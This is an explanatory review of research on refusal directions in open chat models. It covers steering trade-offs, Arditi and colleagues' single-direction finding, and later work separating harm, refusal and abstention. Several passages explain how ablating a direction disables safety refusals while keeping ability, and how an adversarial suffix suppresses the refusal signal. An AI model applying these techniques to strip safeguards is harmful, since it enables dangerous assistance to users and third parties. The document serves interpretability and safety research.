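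### How far a behaviour moves before ability falls

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, November 2026) measured the trade-off that the MMLU test had covered only in part. The study covers the same seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 chat, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gives 56 cases.

For each case, Raj picked the layer where steering had the most effect on a set of validation questions, then tried strengths up to 2 in either direction. A strength qualified only if the model's accuracy on MMLU, a science test and a common-sense test fell by no more than a fixed amount, after allowing for sampling error. Raj chose the qualifying strength that changed the behaviour most and, without changing it further, tested both behaviour and accuracy on new questions.

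| Accuracy loss allowed | Cases where any steering qualified | Cases that passed on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The steering effect averaged 12.5 percentage points on the validation questions and 12.4 on fresh ones, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Under the strictest limit, 23 of the 24 qualifying interventions still changed the behaviour, and most of the failures came from lost accuracy. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because a one-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions per test. Raj also chose each layer only for its effect on behaviour, so steering at another layer might have reduced accuracy less.

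Even when the models stayed within the three-point limit on three tests, their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by an average of 10 points. Raj used only 64 of those problems, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Raj then had another model rate open-ended answers from 0 to 4, using the strengths chosen at the three-point limit. Steering worked as intended for sycophancy, with average scores of 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 when steered down, but steering it up also lowered it, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether steered up or down. On 7 of 24 prompts, Llama 3.1 steered away from refusal was still writing when it reached the 4,096-token limit. This failure can't occur in a test where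 the model only chooses a letter.

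## The 2024 study that found a refusal direction in thirteen open models

Rimsky and colleagues' refusal vector changed which answer letters Llama 2 chose but hardly changed the answers it wrote. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues computed directions from whole requests instead of answer letters, and in each of thirteen open chat models they found one that controlled refusal in ordinary written answers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted their paper for its main track that year.

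Five of the seven authors worked outside the companies that train large models. Andy Arditi was independent, Oscar Obeso and Daniel Paleka were at ETH Zürich, Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland and Wes Gurnee was at MIT. The other two were Nina Panickssery of Anthropic, who had earlier published the Llama 2 steering work as Nina Rimsky, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Arditi and colleagues did much of the work through MATS, an independent programme that brings new researchers to Berkeley for 12 weeks and pairs them with mentors. Nanda mentored the project and Gurnee co-supervised it.

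### Six attention heads that were enough but not needed

The project began as a search for the refusal circuit, meaning the particular components of a model that work together to produce a refusal. Arditi and Obeso were working on this in late 2023, mentored by Panickssery in a Berkeley training programme called SPAR. *Refusal mechanisms* (2023) reports their first experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

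Arditi and Obeso wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions, all of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", so that only the object changed. They then used activation patching, in which a researcher records a component's output on one prompt and substitutes it while the model processes another. Six attention heads mattered most. When they copied those heads' outputs from harmful prompts into a request for a pie recipe, and doubled them, the model refused, responding that it could not explain how to make a pie "or any other food item that can cause harm". Under the same treatment, it declined to help with a teddy bear "or any other living being".

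The opposite experiment failed. Arditi and Obeso gave the model a harmful instruction and replaced the six heads' outputs with harmless ones, but the model still refused strongly. The heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, so other parts of the model must also be able to trigger it.

The team found the rough outline of a circuit but learned little from it. In an April 2024 blog post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they proposed a simpler hypothesis. Many different harmful requests might produce one intermediate feature, a kind of "should refuse" signal, that led the model to refuse. If so, adding the feature should cause refusal and erasing it should prevent refusal. Several components can write to the same direction in the residual stream, so the hypothesis could be true even though no small set of heads was necessary. A later retrospective, evidently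 written by Nanda and attached to the post, calls the idea a fallback.

### The models and the requests

The June paper covers five families of chat models from four companies.

| Family | Developer | Sizes (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 1.8, 7, 14, 72 |
| Yi | 01.AI | 6, 34 |
| Gemma | Google | 2, 7 |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7, 13, 70 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 8, 70 |

For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones came from collections that other researchers had built to test safety training, such as AdvBench. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions. This produced many candidate directions, and the team chose one for each model using another 32 instructions of each kind. They used separate instructions for the final tests, so a direction could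 not succeed merely by fitting the examples used to find it.

These sets are broader than the 2023 prompts about bombs and pies, but less closely matched. A request from a safety benchmark probably differs from an Alpaca request in style and subject as well as in harm, and the subtraction captures all of those differences. The same objection applies to the harmfulness vector that Zou and colleagues computed for Vicuna. The April post shows that in Gemma 7B, beyond a certain depth, harmful and harmless instructions separate cleanly along a single line, and presents this as strong evidence that refusal is one-dimensional. On its own, the separation is weaker evidence than that, because two sets of text that differ in style could separate just as cleanly, so most of the support for the claim comes from the interventions.

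### Why the tokens after the instruction

Arditi and colleagues took activations from the template tokens, the few fixed tokens after the instruction that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's.

One reason is that a chat model processes text from left to right, so the activation at any token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In the question "How do I kill a Python process?", the model reaches "kill" before anything shows that the question is about software. By the time it reaches the template tokens, it has processed the complete request and is about to start its answer.

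The template tokens are also identical for every request. If the researchers had compared activations at the last word of each instruction, they would partly have been comparing the words "bomb" and "pie". At a template token, any difference in activations between two prompts must come from earlier text, through attention. *Refusal mechanisms* had already found a signal at these tokens. When Arditi and Obeso copied the activation at the first template token after a harmful instruction into the same position after the pie instruction, Llama 2 refused, but its refusal was still about pies. They inferred that the model represents the task separately from whether it is harmful.

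### Two ways to score an answer

It is surprisingly hard to count refusals. Arditi and colleagues used two automatic measures, and neither works well alone.

The first is a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". An answer that contains any of them counts as a refusal. This is quick and anyone can reproduce it, but a model can decline in words not on the list, or apologise and then answer anyway. Developers train their models on different refusals, so one list may suit some model families better than others.

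The second measure is Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It classifies an answer by its content, so an apology at the start should not change the result. But an answer can be safe without being a refusal. If an intervention damaged a model so badly that it wrote gibberish, the classifier would probably label the gibberish safe, while the phrase list would count it as a non-refusal. Llama Guard 2 also sometimes marks harmless text as unsafe. Meta's card for its successor, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, reports better results and much lower rates of these false positives. In a study of refusal, such errors would make a model that had stopped refusing look more dangerous than it was.

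The two measures are more useful together because they tend to fail on different answers. If an answer to a harmful request contains no stock refusal phrase and the classifier labels it unsafe, that is fairly good evidence that the model complied. The classifier is little help with harmless requests, because a list of books and a refusal to write one are both safe. The result for those requests therefore depends on the phrase list.

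### Making models refuse harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues tested sufficiency on 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added each model's refusal direction to its activations and checked whether the model began to refuse.

They had a natural choice of strength. Let μ be the average activation on harmful instructions and ν the average on harmless ones. The difference-in-means vector is r = μ − ν, so

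ν + r = μ.

Adding r once, with no multiplier, therefore moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one. This partly addresses the concern that a large push creates a state the model never enters by itself, because the change is the same size as the one that occurs when a user asks for something harmful. Any individual activation may still land somewhere unusual.

Adding the direction caused refusals across the thirteen models. In the paper's example, the researchers asked Gemma 7B to list three benefits of yoga for physical health. The unmodified model listed them, but it refused when the researchers added the direction.

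The April post gives two more examples from the same model. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma declined, responding that providing them "would be unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification (the use of game-like features such as points) is important in education, it replied that gamification was "not appropriate for educational purposes" and could be addictive. A list of stock phrases could easily miss that second answer because it contains no apology and no statement that the model cannot help. The answer is arguably not a refusal, because it discusses gamification and condemns it.

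In April, Arditi and colleagues described the induced refusals as unsurprising, since Zou and colleagues' harmfulness vector had already made Vicuna refuse harmless instructions more often. Arditi and colleagues obtained a far stronger effect, and in many models. The April version of the experiment has another strength, which is that the team chose each direction only by the effect of removing it. Adding the same direction still induced refusals, which would be a strange coincidence if it had nothing to do with refusal.

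### What the authors concluded about safety training

Without the direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests and lost little general ability. The main exception was TruthfulQA, where scores fell slightly but consistently. A small drop there is not very surprising, because the benchmark asks about conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other subjects on which a chat model's caution might help it avoid a false answer.

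Arditi and colleagues concluded that current safety training is brittle, because refusal in the trained models depended on one dimension among thousands. A person who has the weights can disable refusal while leaving intact the knowledge and skills that the training was supposed to guard.

The April post cites work from 2023 in which researchers had already undone safety training cheaply by another method, training models a little further on harmful examples. It also notes that the developers of all these chat models had released base versions with no safety training. The team therefore argued that publication added no new risk, and hoped it would inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models. The later retrospective concedes that demand for the technique was higher than its author had expected, and altered models did circulate widely. The author still guesses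 that open models without refusal would have been available even without the publication.

The word "brittle" applies here to what people can do if they can change a model's internals, which a customer typing into a closed product can't. Dependence on a single direction also isn't unique to safety training. According to the same retrospective, it was already "standard wisdom" among researchers like Nanda that most concepts correspond to single directions. The study's new finding is how cleanly refusal can be separated from the rest of the model. Safety training seems to have taught the models to decline harmful requests while leaving them able to answer, which is much weaker protection than not knowing the answer.

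### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

To say that a direction mediates refusal means that a harmful request changes the model's activations along that direction, and that this change causes the refusal. The paper makes this claim about each model separately. The thirteen models don't share a single refusal direction, and the activations of different models often have different numbers of entries.

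The researchers also describe the paper as an existence proof, which means it shows that at least one such direction exists. They do not show that theirs is the only direction that would pass, or the best one. For example, suppose a toy model's activations each consist of two numbers, and the model refuses whenever they add up to more than 4. Harmful requests produce (3, 3) and harmless ones produce (0, 0). The difference in means is (3, 3), with a length of about 4.24.

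| Direction tested | Harmful request after ablation | Harmless request after adding a vector of length 4.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal (the difference in means) | (0, 0), total 0: answers | (3, 3), total 6: refuses |
| First number only | (0, 3), total 3: answers | (4.24, 0), total 4.24: refuses |
| Second number only | (3, 0), total 3: answers | (0, 4.24), total 4.24: refuses |

All three directions pass both tests, even though the last two are perpendicular to each other. The model in this toy example uses only one quantity, the total, but the tests alone can't identify it. Passing both tests shows that a direction strongly influences refusal, but not that it is the only one that does. Later studies found several such directions.

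The claim is also limited to refusals of harmful instructions, such as requests for malware or disinformation. A chat model may decline other requests because it lacks information or because the question should go to a doctor, and directions found from harmful requests may not control those refusals.

### What the direction might represent

The name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect when researchers add or remove it. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm, danger, or no concept that people have a word for.

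The study's data can't show whether the direction represents "this is harmful" or "I should decline", because the models refuse nearly all of the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones. The two directions would look much the same in such a comparison. Separating them would require harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses.

In one induced refusal, Gemma declined to list books on machine learning and called the request unethical. The direction may have made the model treat an innocent request as harmful. But developers train models on refusals that give moral reasons, so anything that triggers a refusal might also produce those reasons.

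The same paper's study of jailbreaks points slightly the other way. Arditi and colleagues tested an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text found by automatic search that makes a model comply when added to the end of a harmful request. In the smallest Qwen model, the suffix sharply weakened the refusal direction at the template tokens, while random text of the same length weakened it much less. Zou and colleagues had found that Vicuna's harmfulness direction still identified harmful requests when a jailbreak succeeded. If both results are right, a jailbreak can suppress the signal that leads to refusal without suppressing the recognition of harm, so the two are distinct. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different models and different ways of finding a direction, and Arditi and colleagues examined only one suffix in one model.

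The April post mentions a further hint from Zheng and colleagues (2024), who studied how system prompts affect several open models. System prompts changed how readily the models refused but hardly affected the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Instead, they moved the activations in another direction.

Researchers only partly understand how training creates the refusal direction. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues took directions from chat models and measured them in the corresponding base models, before any chat training. Harmful and harmless instructions already differed along those directions. So safety training probably taught the models to refuse using a distinction they had already learned from ordinary text. Rimsky and colleagues had seen something similar when vectors from the Llama 2 base model steered the chat model. Neither result explains how training connects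 the distinction to refusal. Arditi and colleagues also leave open how a model computes the direction from the words of a request and how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal.

### Why the study needed open weights and several families

The team needed the models' weights to test whether an ordinary refusal depends on a particular internal quantity, because they had to read the activations, add to them and remove part of them. Through a paid interface, they could only have shown that a model refuses one request and answers another, that a suffix can stop a refusal, or that telling a model to refuse everything makes it refuse even to discuss yoga. The comparison with base models required a second set of weights for each model, from before its chat training.

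The variety of models mattered because Arditi and Obeso's first experiments had used only Llama 2 chat. A direction found there might have resulted from Meta's training data or the model's unusually cautious refusals. Qwen, Yi and Gemma came from three other developers and had different vocabularies, templates and training data. According to the paper, the Qwen and Yi models learned safe behaviour by imitating example answers, while the Gemma and Llama models learned it from comparisons between answers. A refusal direction appeared under both methods, so it probably isn't a by-product of the reward model or of any one company's training process.

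The thirteen models come from five families, and models in the same family, such as the four Qwen models, share most of their design and training. The effective number of independent pieces of evidence is therefore closer to five. All five families are also fairly similar transformers. This may matter, because the RWKV model, which has a different architecture, produced nonsense under ablation. The evidence was mainly in English, but *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) later tested refusal in 14 languages and found that the direction transferred between them.

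The result also held for Llama 3, which had come out only two months before the paper. But the authors warned that the finding might not extend to larger models, the leading closed models, or future models trained to refuse in some other way.

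## Whether refusal is one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues described their refusal direction as "both necessary and sufficient" for refusal. Later papers have attacked and defended that conclusion, often without agreeing on what it means. They tend to run together three claims:

- **Control:** one direction is enough to make a model refuse or stop refusing.
- **Uniqueness:** only one direction can do this.
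- **Unity:** the model represents refusal as one thing, whatever the reason for it.

The earlier toy model, which refused whenever its two numbers added up to more than 4, shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. One direction controlled its refusals, so the control claim was true, but two other directions also worked, so the uniqueness claim was false. The unity claim was still true because refusal depended only on the sum.

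### Cosine similarity

Much of the dispute is about how similar two directions are. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96.

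The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. Adding either vector raises an activation's first number by 1. If a model's refusals depended only on that number, both directions would cause refusal equally well. A modest similarity therefore doesn't show that two directions have different effects.

Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even a similarity of 0.2 is far higher than chance would produce. This comparison is approximate because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions.

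### Many directions that work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether the refusal direction is unique in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They required that adding a refusal direction make refusal steadily more likely as the strength rises, and that ablating it stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing how it handles harmless ones. They then used gradient descent to search for directions with these properties, whereas Arditi and colleagues had found theirs by subtracting averages.

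Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of working directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every mixture of a few perpendicular directions that uses no negative weights, since a negative weight would push against refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from a cone worked poorly, especially in small models.

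The cones refute the uniqueness claim but are weaker evidence against the unity claim. The toy model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, because every direction between "first number only" and "second number only" passes both tests, yet its refusals depend on a single total.

To challenge unity, the researchers needed directions that work separately from each other. Perpendicular directions look like good candidates. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, ablating v leaves the coordinate along r unchanged:

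r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

This holds only where the ablation takes place. Later layers compute new values from the altered activation, and those values can differ along r. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, the difference-in-means direction became weaker in later layers. Ablating the difference-in-means direction also weakened the perpendicular one in later layers.

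They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer studied. The researchers found several independent directions that influenced refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, ablating several of these together suppressed more refusals than ablating one. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase suppression.

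This is good evidence that refusal depends on more than one signal. But the test only checks whether the directions affect each other, and two signals can be independent and still contribute to the same decision. The researchers also optimised every direction toward the same target answers, which they had produced with the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

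Other working directions can be found without a search. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector from each of seven safety datasets and tested the vectors on Llama 3.1 and on Tülu 3, a chat model whose fine-tuning data are public. All seven could both increase and reduce refusals. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.73 to 0.99 on Tülu and 0.67 to 0.96 on Llama. These scores are generous because a prompt counts as a success if any of the steering strengths tried changed the model's answer.

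### Recognising harm and declining to help

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represented harm or the decision to refuse. To separate the two, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.

One study compared activations at two points, the last token of the instruction and the last template token after it. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to other harmful requests. At the last template token, they were closer to the harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused grouped with other harmless requests at the first point and with refused requests at the second. The activations seem to reflect harmfulness first and the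 decision to refuse a few tokens later.

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the first point and a refusal direction at the second. They report that the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two do different things.

Researchers tested the harmfulness and refusal directions by asking the model whether a user's request could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, it answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

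The unchanged answer about the cake is less informative than it looks, because "No" is a word of refusal as well as the correct answer. The refusal direction may have just made that word more likely. When the researchers asked about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct "Certainly" to "No". A commenter on the blog post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not a refusal to answer. A researcher from the project suggested in reply that the direction may act shallowly, by producing words that mean refusal. Even so, the harmfulness and refusal directions have opposite effects on the same answer, which would be hard to explain if they represented the same thing.

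The researchers also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal intact, as Zou and colleagues' results on Vicuna had suggested. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal.

These findings undermine the idea that the refusal direction is the model's representation of harm. They are weaker evidence against the claim that refusal is a single direction, because harm could be one cause of a single decision to refuse. According to the blog post, harmfulness directions also vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent, as we would expect if different kinds of harm led to the same decision.

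### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, using versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and the first Qwen chat model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Six kinds involved safety or professional boundaries, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified advice. Four involved requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person, and the last was over-refusal.

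In Gemma, the cosine similarity between directions for different kinds was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same kind mostly had similarities of 0.95 or more, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

The values near 0.5 are harder to interpret because, for ten of the eleven kinds, the researchers subtracted an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts, which makes the results more alike. Suppose two kinds of request have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the harmless average is (0, 0, 1). Subtracting gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a similarity of 0.5 even though the three averages have a similarity of 0 with each other. A similarity of 0.5 is therefore not evidence that half of refusal is shared.

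Adding the directions provides better evidence. Joad and colleagues tested each one on 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for five of the eleven directions. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Direction computed from | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
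|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Over-refusal | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Abilities the model lacks | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Both rates rose together for almost every direction. Across eleven directions and three models, the share of prompts handled correctly stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%, so steering made the models refuse more without making them better at choosing what to refuse. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. At these strengths, however, most models refuse nearly everything, so differences between directions would be hard to see. Weaker settings produced broadly the same trade-off, although the directions unrelated to safety took effect more gradually.

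The way the models refused differed more. When the researchers steered Gemma with the direction from incomplete requests, it responded that it didn't understand. With the direction from requests that treat it as a person, it responded that it was an AI and couldn't act in the world, even when asked how to steal from an old lady. The effect was less clear in other models. In Llama, for example, safety language was the most common type of refusal for nine of the eleven directions.

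The researchers looked for a shared component using sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite an activation as a small number of active features, each meant to correspond to something a person can recognise. A small core of features was active across all eleven kinds of refusal, and a longer list was specific to particular styles or subjects. Adding about ten refusal features together raised refusal and over-refusal much as the original directions did.

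The feature names are less reliable. Another language model helped label them, and some shared features received labels about harm in one dataset and about the model's abilities in another.

Ablation revealed differences that adding directions had not. Ablating the safety direction mostly stopped the models from refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the four non-safety groups. One direction can therefore control safety refusals without controlling every kind of non-compliance.

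### Questions with no good answer

Two studies from November 2026 and one from September examined whether refusing a harmful request resembles abstention, in which a model declines a question it can't answer reliably.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used closely matched prompts to compare refusals of unanswerable requests with refusals of unsafe ones. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same format. In each set, one prompt was unanswerable (for instance, it asked for a fictional person's phone number), one was unsafe (for instance, it concerned a real and sensitive target), and the other two were answerable versions of these. They subtracted each answerable version from its partner, so the two directions didn't share a harmless average. The cosine similarity between the directions was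 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, at the layer where it was highest.

A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues propose that a shared signal first leads the model to decline, and that later layers then supply the reason. Their choice of prompts may have inflated the overlap between the two kinds of refusal. Asking for a fictional person's phone number also looks like a privacy problem, so some of the knowledge refusals may have been partly safety refusals.

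Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, found much less alignment in Qwen3-4B. The directions for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional things and harmful requests had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.19 with each other. They used pairs of prompts that differed only in the part that should make the model abstain. For example, they asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without specifying the 2006 film.

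The directions still interacted. Subtracting the one for ambiguous questions reduced abstention on questions about fictional things but barely affected refusals of harmful requests. Subtracting the one for harmful requests affected both other kinds of abstention. In one case, Itai and colleagues asked who played a nonexistent character. The unmodified model expressed uncertainty, but after the subtraction it named a nonexistent actress.

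The prompts probably explain part of the gap between these studies. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, in Qwen3-1.7B, the difference in means between abstentions and wrong answers reflected the subject of the question and how recent it was. A probe's direction corresponded more closely to the opening words of a hedged answer. A cosine similarity between two difference-in-means directions can therefore partly measure how similar the questions are.

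Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, looked for a direction shared by several kinds of abstention in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3. They computed directions from questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and questions with false premises, then extracted their main shared component. Adding this component made the models abstain on 88% to 93% of ordinary trivia questions they had previously tried to answer.

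The wording of Llama's response again depended on which direction was added. The researchers asked it who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony. It responded that no such person was on record when they added the abstention direction, and "I can't provide information on that" when they added the safety-refusal direction.

Pushing the models away from abstention also weakened their refusal of harmful prompts. They failed to refuse 72% to 100% of the harmful prompts in the test, although the researchers had found the abstention direction using only harmless questions. Removing that direction's overlap with the safety-refusal direction reduced this effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it. Failing to refuse doesn't always mean giving a harmful answer, so these figures don't measure how much dangerous help the models gave. Lim and colleagues conclude that abstention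 and safety refusal are distinct, but that changing one can change the other.

### A toy model that fits most of these results

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first measures a general tendency to decline, the second measures signs of harm, and the third measures signs that a question has no answer. The model declines whenever the first number is above 1. A harmful request produces (3, 3, 0), an unanswerable question produces (3, 0, 3), and an ordinary request produces (0, 0, 0). The safety direction is then (3, 3, 0), the abstention direction is (3, 0, 3), and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

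Adding either direction to an ordinary request makes the model decline, but the reason, as measured by the other two numbers, differs between the directions. The table shows the effects of removing or subtracting the directions. For the last row, researchers remove the part of the abstention direction that overlaps with the safety direction, rescale the result to the original length, and then subtract it.

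| Intervention | Harmful request | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the safety direction | (0, 0, 0): answers | (1.5, −1.5, 3): declines |
| Subtract the abstention direction | (0, 3, −3): answers | (0, 0, 0): answers |
| Subtract it without the overlap | (1.27, 4.73, −3.46): declines | (1.27, 1.73, −0.46): declines |

The first row resembles Joad and colleagues' finding that refusals unrelated to safety partly remain after the safety direction is removed. In the second row, the model answers a harmful request even though its harm signal is still 3, much as Zhao and colleagues observed in some jailbreaks. In the last row, the push to decline falls from 3 to 1.27 even without the overlap. The model would now answer a request that started with a weaker push, so the effect is smaller but still present, as in two of Lim and colleagues' three models.

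The toy model contains one shared push to decline and separate reasons for declining, so the claim that refusal is one direction is partly true of it. If the directions contained different amounts of the shared push, the model could also produce lopsided effects like those Itai and colleagues found. The model would need several separate signals feeding the first number to account for Wollschläger and colleagues' independent directions.

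### How many dimensions control refusal

If every refusal relied on the same direction, ablating the safety direction should at least weaken all of them. Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on refusals that a user asks for (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*). They told a model to refuse every request and then asked it a harmless question, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion.

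They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably. Control means that adding the directions causes the behaviour, ablating them suppresses it, and the text stays coherent. If the dimensionality is t, control should improve, or at least not get worse, as researchers add dimensions up to t, and then level off. They tried one, two, three and five dimensions on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, using three methods to find the directions.

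For refusals caused by safety training, one dimension was enough in both models, and adding more brought little improvement. All three methods found a working direction in Qwen, and two of them did in Llama. These results support the control claim for safety refusals and count against the uniqueness claim. They are also slightly at odds with Wollschläger and colleagues' finding that several independent directions together suppressed more refusals than one. However, that finding came from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which Wang and colleagues did not test. Adding directions also can't improve the result much when one already suppresses nearly all refusals.

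Five dimensions were not enough to control the refusals that users asked for. Ablating them had little effect in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made much of the text incoherent. Ablating the directions from safety refusals barely suppressed requested refusals. The toy model can't explain this result, because if all refusals shared a push to decline, the ablation should have weakened it.

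Requested refusals may not need more than five dimensions. Wang and colleagues computed the safety directions from activations at the end of the request, just before the model answers. For requested refusals, they used activations at the end of a complete answer, after the model had already refused. Those activations may reflect that the model has refused and contain little of what caused the refusal. If so, adding more dimensions from the end of the answer might not help, and a single direction from the end of the request might still work. An instruction to refuse everything also stays in the prompt while the model writes, so later tokens can attend to it again.

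## How a refusal vector takes effect inside the model

When a researcher adds a steering vector at one layer, the model produces the refusal text many layers later. In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues traced what happens in between in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They concluded that the vector changes what the models' attention heads copy from one token to another much more than it changes which tokens the heads attend to.

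### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention head's work splits into two separable parts.

One part of an attention head determines how much weight the head gives each token. The head computes a list of numbers called a query from the current token's activation, and another list called a key from the activation of each token so far. The dot product of the query with each token's key is that token's score, and the head converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

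The other part determines what the head copies. The head computes a value from each token, averages these values using the attention weights, and converts the result into a vector that it adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and copies (1, 0) from the first and (0, 2) from the second. It adds

0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.4).

Now a researcher adds a steering vector to both tokens, and the head converts that vector into (1, 1). The head copies (2, 1) and (1, 3) instead, and adds

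0.8 × (2, 1) + 0.2 × (1, 3) = (1.8, 1.4).

The output rises by exactly (1, 1). It would rise by the same amount with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, because the weights always add up to 1. So when a researcher adds the same vector at every token, its direct effect on what a head copies doesn't depend on which tokens the head attends to. In real models the amount varies somewhat, because they rescale activations before each layer. The vector could also change the queries and keys, and therefore the weights, but it would take experiments to find out how much that matters.

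### Activation patching, step by step

Arditi and Obeso had used activation patching to find six attention heads that could make Llama 2 refuse. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
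3. Check how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other component of interest.

If the answer changes to "Paris", the replaced activation carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The experiment doesn't test for anything the two prompts share, such as being in English. To find where the model represents the prompt's language, a researcher would patch from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt.

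If either of two components is enough to produce a behaviour, patching in either one will produce it, but patching out only one will change nothing because the other still works. Arditi and Obeso's six heads fit this pattern.

Researchers can also patch a single connection, or edge, between two components. Patching every edge separately takes a long time, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 32,491 of them (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). A quicker method estimates each edge's effect by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient. Where the gradient is flat, this estimate is close to zero even if the real effect is large. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points between the two runs.

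### From one word to a whole answer

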